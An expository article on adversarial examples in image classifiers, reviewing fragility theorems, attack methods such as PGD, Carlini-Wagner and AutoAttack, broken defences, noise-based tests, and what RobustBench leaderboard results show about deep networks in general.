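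The theorem extends this to m training images of length √d. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between any two different images, and let each class make up at least a fraction c of the images. If m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), then for every network that meets the KKT conditions, whatever its width, a single vector z can reverse the label of every training image. Subtracting z reverses the positive labels, and adding it reverses the negative ones. The length of z is at most on the order of √(d/m)/c. Yet some network with one hidden unit per image labels the same images correctly and keeps those labels under any change up to a fifth of an image's length. The proof of fragility has four steps.

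1. The KKT conditions make each unit's weight vector a weighted sum of training images. In a unit with a positive output weight, positive images enter with a plus sign and negative images with a minus sign. In a unit with a negative output weight, the signs are reversed.
2. Let z be a small multiple of the sum of all positive images minus the sum of all negative ones. Because the images are nearly perpendicular, z points along the weights of every positive unit and against those of every negative unit.
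3. Subtracting z from a positive image therefore lowers or preserves the input to every positive unit and raises the input to the negative ones. Part of z brings the negative units up to their thresholds, and the rest pushes them beyond.
4. The negative units must be strong enough to produce −1 on the negative training images. This sets a minimum rate at which their output grows along the path, so a short z takes the total from 1 to −1.

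The vector depends only on the training images, so it fools every network that training could converge to. Shared training data could therefore explain transfer between networks, as could the smooth generators of Fawzi and colleagues.

The limit on m is severe. For d = 3,072, it allows 1,024 exactly perpendicular images, but only about eight random points on the sphere. Even two images must have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.17, whereas two images of random noise with pixel values between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. A corollary applies the limit only to images whose output is exactly at the margin, and guarantees fragility only for those images.

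Experiments suggest that the effect also occurs outside the conditions the proof assumes. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points, with d between 100 and 1,000. At least 92 percent of the points ended up at or near the margin, and a single vector much shorter than √d changed the labels of all those points. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

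### From training images to new ones

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved a version for new inputs in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form k clusters, and all points in a cluster share a label. Each cluster is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate, around a centre at distance √d from the origin, and the centres are nearly perpendicular to each other. With about ln²(d) training examples per cluster, or 64 for d = 3,072, every network that meets the KKT conditions is accurate on new inputs. But when the classes are of comparable size, a single perturbation vector of length at most of the order of √(d/k) changes the label it predicts for nearly all of them. Another network with one hidden layer is just as accurate and tolerates changes of length up to √d/8.

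The robust network assigns one unit to each cluster, so near any input its output depends on only one cluster's centre. Frei and colleagues compare the trained network to a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of all k centres, each with the sign of its label. When the centres are perpendicular, the distance from an image to this classifier's boundary is 1/√k of the image's length, which is a tenth for 100 clusters and a hundredth for 10,000. They prove that the trained network, though not linear, is also sensitive to all the centres at once.

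If the clusters are tight, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest example in the same training data is robust to perturbations of order √d. The training data therefore do not explain the network's vulnerability.

Photographs are also far from meeting these conditions. With σ = 1, even two clusters with perpendicular centres satisfy the inequality only when d is above about 1.4 million, while a 224×224 colour image has d = 150,528. At d = 3,072, the inequality allows nine clusters if σ = 1/√d, but then the images in a cluster differ from its centre by only about 1.8 percent of their length.

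Networks in use also break other premises, since they have many layers and their training stops long before the limit that the theorem describes. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) shows how slow the approach to that limit can be. It studies a network with two hidden units and two training points, −1 and 1. In this case, margin maximization does lead to the most robust boundary, at 0. But for almost all starting weights, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps of gradient descent. Halving the distance left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps, and halving it again takes about a trillion.

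The conclusion can also change with the activation function. Smorodinsky and colleagues report that Min and Vidal proved that gradient flow finds robust networks on clustered data if the hidden units use a polynomial version of ReLU. They also warn that Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, may converge to different weights.

Neither fragility theorem appears to apply to adversarial training, though this is inferred from their premises, not proved. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on altered images, so the KKT conditions for the unaltered images no longer describe the network it produces. If the loss gets low enough under every allowed change, the training images have no adversarial examples within the budget. Neither theorem establishes whether training reaches such a loss, or whether the robustness carries over to new images.

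### Directions without training data

A network can also keep part of its initial fragility because training never changes part of its weights. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) assume that all images lie in a linear subspace, leaving ℓ perpendicular directions in which no image varies. They train only the first layer. The part of each unit's weight vector perpendicular to the data then stays exactly at its random starting value, as with the linear classifier trained on 30 perpendicular images.

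A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows the effect. The training points are (10, 0) with label +1 and (−10, 0) with label −1. The units have fixed output weights of +1 and −1 and start with weight vectors (0.02, 0.5) and (−0.02, −0.5). Because both points have a second coordinate of zero, training changes only the first coordinate of each weight vector. When the outputs reach ±1, the weight vectors are (0.1, 0.5) and (−0.1, −0.5), and the network computes 0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂.

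A vertical boundary would be 10 away from each training point. The learned boundary is tilted and is only 1/√(0.1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.96 away. Starting the second weights at ±0.05 instead of ±0.5 raises the distance to 8.9. Longer training also increases the distance, because it enlarges the first weights. Even with starting weights of ±0.5, the distance is 7.1 by the time the outputs reach ±5.

For a network with m hidden units, Melamed and colleagues prove that some perpendicular change flips the label at x and has a length of at most

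8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k) · √(d/ℓ),

where k is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current label. The direction is the same for every input in the subspace. Their proof needs ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d), which permits at most eight hidden units when d = 3,072. If a quarter of the units count towards k and the output is 1, the bound is at least 45, while an image of typical length in this setting measures 55. The theorem therefore establishes how the distance scales but gives no useful figure for small images.

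Real images satisfy the premise only approximately. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 principal directions account for 95 percent of the variance. The other 2,856 account for the remaining 5 percent, so training still changes the weights along them, but more slowly. Melamed and colleagues leave open what happens when the data lie on a curved surface.

Ordinary training choices can also remove the effect. An ℓ2 penalty on the weights shrinks the untouched part by a constant factor at every step. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, that part shrinks 78-fold in about 87,000 steps. At d = 3,072, this is enough for their stronger guarantee, a perpendicular slope of at most 1/√d. In experiments with a three-layer network on MNIST images reduced to 32 principal directions, smaller initial weights made perpendicular attacks harder but barely affected attacks within the subspace.

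This theorem should not apply to adversarial training either, though this is again an inference. The altered images leave the subspace, so their gradients change the weights that the original images could not change. Alterations confined to the subspace would not change those weights.

### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that doesn't depend on how training works. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant Lip(f), the largest ratio between a change in the output of f and the change in the input that causes it. Take n training examples with d input values each, scaled so that inputs have length about 1. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise: even for a known input, the label still varies, with average variance σ² > 0. With high probability, every function f in a class with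 p parameters satisfies

mean squared training error ≤ σ² − ε  ⇒  Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. The parameters must be of limited size, and f must change smoothly with them. For networks with D layers, the general bound has Dp in place of p.

The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on almost all of the data. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that this assumption gives a better bound than a general-purpose one only when L is below about √d, which is about 55 for d = 3,072.

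The proof is mainly a counting argument. A single smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs, so the probability that it matches n random labels of +1 and −1 is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For M such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most about M·exp(−nd/L²). Up to logarithmic factors, a class with p parameters behaves like a finite set with ln M ≈ p, so some function in the class can fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Bubeck and Sellke also show that this bound is nearly the best possible, since a sum of smooth bumps, one around each example, fits all the labels with n(d + 1) parameters and a constant L.

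For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, so √(nd/p) is about 10 for a network with 1.5 million parameters. But in the version of the proof with explicit constants, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for normally distributed inputs is at least 100 times smaller. This puts the bound below 1, and any function that goes from −1 to +1 within a distance of 2 already needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

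A function can have a large Lipschitz constant without having errors near test images, because one steep place anywhere in the input space is enough to make the constant large. Suppose the correct label is always +1, but a tenth of the training labels are −1 by mistake. A function can fit them all by equalling +1 everywhere except within 0.1 of each mislabelled example, where it dips to −1. Its Lipschitz constant is 20. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about 1.4 apart, so a new input is almost certainly more than 1 from every mislabelled example and has no errors within a distance of 0.9.

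The noise assumption is also essential. Without noise, the class could contain a smooth function that gives every label correctly. Image datasets contain some mislabelled and ambiguous pictures, but it is unclear how much noise to assume. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively suggest treating the difficult few percent of MNIST as noise. Using an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead of 784, they estimate that a robust MNIST network needs one to ten million parameters. In the experiments they compare this with, robust accuracy became high between 200,000 and three million parameters. For ImageNet they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than the robustly trained networks of the time had. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

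The inequality still applies under adversarial training, because it covers every function in the class regardless of how it was found. Training can avoid the inequality's premise by not fitting the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke point to early stopping as one way to do this. A larger network removes the obstacle but may still not be robust, since the theorem of Frei and colleagues holds at any width. Bubeck and Sellke left open whether the law needs a limit on the size of the weights for networks with one hidden layer. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) takes up this case.

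### More examples

A large enough network still has to learn from a limited number of examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) considers two normally distributed classes in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. Each coordinate has a standard deviation on the order of d^(1/4), about 7 for d = 3,072, while a typical coordinate of θ has a magnitude of about 1. One example x with label y is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier with weight vector w = yx.

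This works because the noise mostly cancels. In the score w·x for a new input, the true differences between the classes add up to about d, which exceeds the remaining noise if the constant in the standard deviation is small enough. But an ℓ∞ attacker can use the noise in the weights. As with random linear classifiers, the best attack changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is on the order of ε·d^(5/4). For a fixed ε and large enough d, this exceeds d. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the classifier becomes robust once n is on the order of ε²√d.

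Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other method does much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/ln(d) examples, any learning algorithm has an average error under attack of nearly one half, the same as always giving one answer. This limit applies to adversarial training too, but more data can overcome it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) notes that Bhagoji and colleagues later extended the result to other norms with a tight bound.

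Photographs don't meet the premise that classes have a simple shape, and the number of examples needed for robustness depends on that shape. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the normal distributions with pixels that are either −1 or +1, linear classifiers still needed many more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy, but a classifier that first rounds each pixel to −1 or +1 needed no more. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding the rounding step made robust training on them much easier. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the training images even under attack but did far worse on test images, which is consistent with a shortage of data but does not prove it.

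*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) limits how large such a shortage can be. If a list of F candidates contains a robust classifier for every version of the task, a number of training examples proportional to ln F is enough to find one by choosing the candidate with the fewest errors under attack on the training set. For the two normal classes, about 2^d candidates are enough, so the number of examples is of order d. The paper proves similar limits for data from generative networks. Trying every candidate could take exponential time, but adversarial training attempts the same selection approximately.

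### More computation

For some tasks, a robust classifier exists but no algorithm in a broad class can learn one efficiently. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task in which a linear rule is accurate and easy to learn, and a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to find a robust classifier. Their result covers algorithms that use the data only through statistical queries, each of which returns the average of some function of input and label, with a small error. Even if that error is exponentially small in d, learning a classifier robust to tiny changes takes exponentially many queries. This limit applies to gradient descent, including adversarial training by gradient descent, because the gradients are averages over examples.

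*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the hardness to all efficient algorithms under a standard cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from true randomness. In the paper's task, inputs in one class are a 0 followed by such a string, and inputs in the other are a 1 followed by truly random bits. The first bit gives the label, but an attacker who always sets it to 0 forces the classifier to distinguish the pseudorandom strings from the random ones, which no efficiently learned classifier can do.

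A secret key makes the strings distinguishable, so a robust classifier exists. But Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) point out in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that this classifier is efficient only against a fixed number of changed bits, because it must try every possible correction. For strings of 256 bits, three changes mean about 2.8 million attempts, and ten mean about 3 × 10¹⁷. By adding error-correcting codes, they built tasks where an efficient classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of all bits but is infeasible to learn. They also built tasks for which robust classifiers exist but none is efficient.

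No theorem shows that classifying photographs is one of these tasks, and Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it is. They prove that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, the task can be used to build a one-way function, a basic component of cryptography that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Under further natural conditions, it also yields a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if image classification yielded such tools, and they suggest that researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. Their proof uses a strict definition of "hard to learn", in which a single efficient attacker defeats every efficiently learned classifier. Robust image classifiers could still be hard to learn in a weaker sense that yields no cryptography.

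## How an attack measures the distance to an error

None of these theorems gives the robustness of a particular trained network, so researchers measure it by attacking the network. A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can check. If its true label is unchanged, the image proves that the network has an error within the stated distance of the original image. A failed attack doesn't prove that there is no such error, because the search may have missed one.

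Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that if an attack is weak and often fails, the upper limit it sets on robustness may be too high to be useful. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that one working attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender must show that no attack can work.

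### Projected gradient descent

An attack needs a quantity to increase, usually the cross-entropy loss L = −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true label. The network computes a score for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The loss is close to 0 when the network is confident and right, and it rises as p falls.

Instead of the single step of the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient of this loss before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train them. For an ℓ∞ budget ε and a step size α, the update is

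xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sgn(∇L(xₜ))).

The printed formula takes the gradient at the original image x, but the method needs it at the current image xₜ.

1. Start from a random image x₀ within the budget of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α, up where its slope is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Apply the projection Π, which returns any value that has moved more than ε from its original, or outside the valid range, to the nearest allowed value.
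5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check the label.

Suppose a pixel value starts at grey step 120, the budget is 8 steps and α is 2. Four upward moves take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so the projection puts it back at 128. If the slope changes sign as the other pixels change, the value can come down again, which cannot happen in a single-step attack.

PGD tests whether it can find an error within a fixed budget for each image. It does not measure the distance to the nearest error. The robust accuracy it yields depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of 8 grey levels, its accuracy was 56.1 percent under the single-step attack, 50.0 percent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 percent under twenty. On MNIST, increasing the search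 from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered another network's accuracy from 93.2 to 89.3 percent.

They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images, and the final losses were nearly the same every time. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not find points with much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

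### Searching for the smallest change

Other attacks look for the shortest change that works. Carlini and Wagner choose a wrong label t and search for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is the amount by which the highest score among the other labels exceeds the score of t, or 0 if t already leads. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the search barely leaves the original image, and if it is too large, the search rushes towards the wrong label and ignores the distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search for the smallest c that works, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value they try. They keep pixel values valid by writing each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searching over w. At the end they round to whole grey steps and check that the rounded image still fools the network.

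For each image, this attack reports the length of the shortest successful change it found. The true distance to an error is at most that length and may be much less. Carlini and Wagner tried several choices of f on the same MNIST network, with randomly chosen target labels. The average length was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the difference of scores. Both versions succeeded every time, so the lengths found with cross-entropy were at least 25 percent too long on average, which the success rate did not show.

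"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" tested its attack on defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network to reproduce the softened output probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent, but the new attack succeeded on every image.

### An ensemble of attacks

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many of these failures to the loss and the step size.

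The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Suppose the true label's score is 1.1 higher than any other, and someone multiplies all the scores by 100. The predicted label stays the same for every image, so the network is as robust as before. But the lead is now 110, and the probability of each other label is at most e⁻¹¹⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then also zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the image. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradients vanished in this way for almost every pixel value. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

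Their alternative loss takes the true label's score minus the highest other score, divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and reverses the sign. If the true label scores 9 and the other two labels score 7 and 1, the loss is −2/8 = −0.25, and multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged.

APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best image found. On 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, average robust accuracy was 54.84 percent under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy and 48.53 percent under APGD with the new loss.

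AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks on the leaderboard, combines APGD with each of the two losses, a minimum-distance attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks it was more than 10 percent lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

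### Defences that only hid the errors

A defence *masks* its gradients if nearby errors exist but following the gradients doesn't lead to them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly, within the budgets set in the defences' own papers. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training.

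Some of the seven defences processed the image before classifying it, with steps such as rounding its pixel values. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient disappears. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real defence but computed the gradient as if the preprocessing had left the image unchanged. For other defences, which altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many draws.

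They also list signs that an attack is failing because it is flawed, rather than because the classifier is robust. One is a single-step attack that succeeds more often than an iterative one, and another is a success rate that does not grow with the perturbation budget. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. With pixel values between 0 and 1, for example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can have a true robust accuracy above 10 percent on ten equally common classes.

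Later papers report the same pattern. According to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), strong attacks designed for particular defences, including attacks by Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, routinely broke new defences. The paper also describes networks that kept about 80 to 90 percent accuracy under a standard PGD attack, although stronger attacks could break them fully. These networks were fully differentiable, so masking can occur without rounding or similar steps. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary trained networks for reading ballots and traces them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

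One recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", combines predictions from several layers of a network given noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Its designers tested it with AutoAttack and noted that large changes optimized to produce a given label looked like that label's class, which is common in robust networks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked it at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy remaining on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs. Each "plus" row adds a technique to the attack in the row above.

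| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| plus attacking a copy that simply averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| plus averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| plus more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this attack and a similar one based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

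Even with only 100 images, the sampling error on the CIFAR-10 result is about three percentage points, far too small to explain a fall from 62 to 11 percent. The largest single drop came from replacing the rule that combines the layers, because that rule had been masking the gradients.

An existing test would have exposed the problem. It retrains the network's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. The attack found these examples in only 60 percent of cases.

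Successful attacks need checking as well. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, a bug made the changes to the images up to ten times larger than the budget allowed, so the successful attacks did not prove what the report claimed. One of the defence's designers found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images and used a separate program to test them against the original defence.

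Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, describes a simpler failure in SABRE, a defence accepted at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading security conference. Correcting one line of its evaluation code reduced its robust accuracy to 0 percent. Its designers changed the defence three times in response, and Carlini broke each version by changing a single line or setting.

This record of broken defences is a good reason to distrust a high robust accuracy until other researchers have tried to lower it. Each failure also adds to the evidence for the empirical claim, though not for the data claim. But Zhang and colleagues name adversarial training as the one defence without a proof that has not failed.

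### Why random noise rarely finds an error

Errors lie close to most images, but random changes rarely reach them. This is because a random change of length r in n dimensions moves an image only about r/√n towards any given flat boundary. For a 32×32 colour image, that is about r/55.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turn this into a bound. Suppose a flat boundary passes at distance ε from an image, and someone draws random changes evenly from a ball of radius δ > ε. The probability that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

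½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

With n = 3,072, this is about 3 in 10²⁸ when δ is five times ε, and about one in ten million when δ is ten times ε.

Their experiments used a separate network to tell apart each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median results, the networks labelled 95.8 percent of test images correctly and a gradient attack found an error near 90 percent of them. They also tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. When the changes were up to twice as long as the successful attack, at least one fooled the network on only 0.17 percent of these images. This share was 2.6 percent at five times the length and 41 percent at ten times. For two standard ImageNet networks, the share at ten times the length was 2.5 and 1.4 percent.

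The 41 percent is much higher than the bound allows. At one chance in ten million per draw, 2,000 draws should succeed on at most one image in 5,000. Real boundaries may not be flat, or the attack, which measured the distance along one direction, may have missed the nearest error. If it overestimated the distance by a factor of about 1.6, the 2,000 draws would have a 50 percent chance of success even with a flat boundary.

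### What errors in noise imply

Although noise is a poor way to find the nearest error, the few errors it does find carry information about distance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image. Suppose the network mislabels a share μ < ½ of the noisy copies. By the isoperimetric inequality for normal variables, the share of copies that are errors or lie within ε of one is at least

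Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

This bound reaches one half at ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so for any network, at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error.

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of μ = 1 percent, the distance to an error is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise has a length of about 0.1 × 55.4 ≈ 5.5, more than twenty times that distance. The leaderboard's ℓ2 budget is 0.5. For the typical noisy copy to be at least that far from an error, a network could mislabel at most about one copy in 3.5 million.

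The bound applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image. A network could mislabel an input only if it lies more than 5.71 from the clean image. About 1 percent of the noisy copies lie that far out, and the typical copy is only 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires. Yet the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error. To draw a conclusion about the clean image, we need a further assumption, such as a flat boundary. If the boundary is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

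Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network had a 1 percent error rate and compared the predicted distance with that of the nearest error PGD could find. For most images, the two distances were close. The largest deviations were in the adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted. Individual images can also deviate a lot. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error labelled "miniature poodle" at 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189, but a search that accepted any wrong label found another error at 0.024.

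The distance from the noisy copies to an error can be bounded without any assumption about the boundary. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.1 and measured its errors at the same noise level. For about 40 percent of test images, it mislabelled at least one noisy copy in a thousand. The theorem implies that at least half of the noisy copies of each of those images lie within 0.31 of an error. This result applies to a real trained network and depends only on the sampled error rates and the assumption that the noise leaves the true labels unchanged, not on the strength of any attack.

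Testing with noise can therefore reveal when a defence has only hidden its errors from gradient-based attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. But poor accuracy in noise does not prove that a network is fragile around clean images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small ℓ∞ changes far better than an ordinary one, yet with noise of σ = 0.3 it labelled only 78.2 percent of images correctly, compared with 96.9 percent for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a violation of the flat-boundary assumption, because the network appears to have learned to compare pixel values with a threshold.

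## From the networks tested to deep networks in general

Each attack or noise test measures one network, but people state the empirical claim as a fact about deep networks in general, most of which nobody has attacked. How far the results generalize depends on which networks researchers have tested and how similar those networks are.

### Which networks researchers have tested

The largest uniform set of measurements comes from the RobustBench leaderboards. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 networks there that were built to be robust, dating from 2018 to 2024. Of these, 98 are tested on CIFAR-10 and 38 on CIFAR-100 (pictures of the same size in 100 classes) at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 30 on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and 20 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

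Many networks have been tested, but most of them are similar. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 74 of the 98 robust networks are WideResNets or contain one. A WideResNet is a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its own input. Most of the others are smaller networks of the same general type, and only three are transformers, which work by comparing image patches with one another. Most of the 98 use some form of adversarial training.

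Individual papers have attacked many ordinary networks as well, starting with digit classifiers in 2013. Some recent comparisons include a wider range of such networks than the leaderboards do. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers 36 vision models, from a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet to models trained on billions of images.

The four leaderboards cover only two norms (ℓ2 and ℓ∞), one task (naming the main object in a picture), and one training method (gradient descent). Bunzel notes that the three datasets have not changed for years.

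### What an unbroken run of failures can show

Suppose someone draws N networks independently from a fixed population, and every one of them fails some test of robustness. If a share q of the population would have passed, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − q)^N. At 95 percent confidence we can rule out every q for which this chance is below 0.05, so the largest share that remains possible is

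q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studied 18 networks, a large number for a paper that examines each one closely. For N = 18, the shortcut gives an upper limit of 17 percent and the exact formula gives 15 percent. Even if all 18 had been independent draws and all had failed, about one network in seven could still be robust. The limit falls to 1.6 percent with 186 networks and drops below 1 percent with 299.

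The same arithmetic supports a much stronger claim about images. The leaderboard includes one WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training, which labels 94.78 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 0 percent at 8/255. The test set has 10,000 images, so AutoAttack found an error near all 9,478 that the network labeled correctly. If the test images are independent draws from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, at most about 0.03 percent of the images this network gets right have no error within that budget. An older copy of RobustBench also lists 0 percent for this network at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The evidence that nearly every correctly labeled image has an error nearby is therefore very strong for this network, but the evidence that the same holds for other networks comes from a far smaller sample.

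### Why published networks are not independent draws

The leaderboard entries build on one another, and some reuse another entry's network. The first-place network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The second-place network is the same one with an extra operation inserted between its layers, and the seventh is the fourth with the same operation added. The sixteenth builds on the eleventh. Bartoldson and colleagues also took their training method from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), the paper behind the fifth entry.

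Related networks tend to fail together, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of networks tested. If 18 networks came from six families whose members always passed or failed as a group, the effective sample size would be six, and the upper limit would rise from 15 to 39 percent. Nobody has measured how strongly results are correlated across published networks, so the figure can't be corrected.

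Selection also biases the evidence, in both directions. People submit networks to a robustness leaderboard because they believe they are unusually robust, so the entries should do better than networks in everyday use. But RobustBench also restricts which models it accepts so that a standard attack can assess them reliably. This would exclude a very different kind of classifier whose robustness a standard attack cannot measure.

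A larger problem is that "deep networks" does not name a population anyone can sample. It could mean the networks now in use, those that the usual training methods tend to produce, or every setting of the weights in a given architecture. A sample can limit how common robust networks are among those people already make, but not among designs that do not exist yet. Suppose someone in 2014 had drawn 1,000 networks from those then in use and found that all of them made errors near almost every image. The 3/N limit on the share of robust networks would have been 0.3 percent, which would have been correct for the networks of 2014. It would not have applied to networks made by adversarial training with PGD, which appeared three years later and produced networks that keep the right label on a large share of attacked images.

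### "Nearly every", in figures

The usual sentence says that nearly every correctly classified input has a nearby misclassified one. For any network on the leaderboard we can work out how large a share that is. Every image that survives the attacks was also correct before them, so the share of correctly classified images for which an attack found an error is

1 − (robust accuracy)/(clean accuracy),

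where clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly. For the leading CIFAR-10 network, this is 1 − 73.71/93.68, or 21.3 percent.

The table applies the formula to the standard network and to some of the most robust ones. It includes two vision transformers from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025). The group reported those results itself, and the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026 did not include the network tested at 8/255.

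| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct images with an error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, top of the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ViT-L/2, a vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% | 21.7% |
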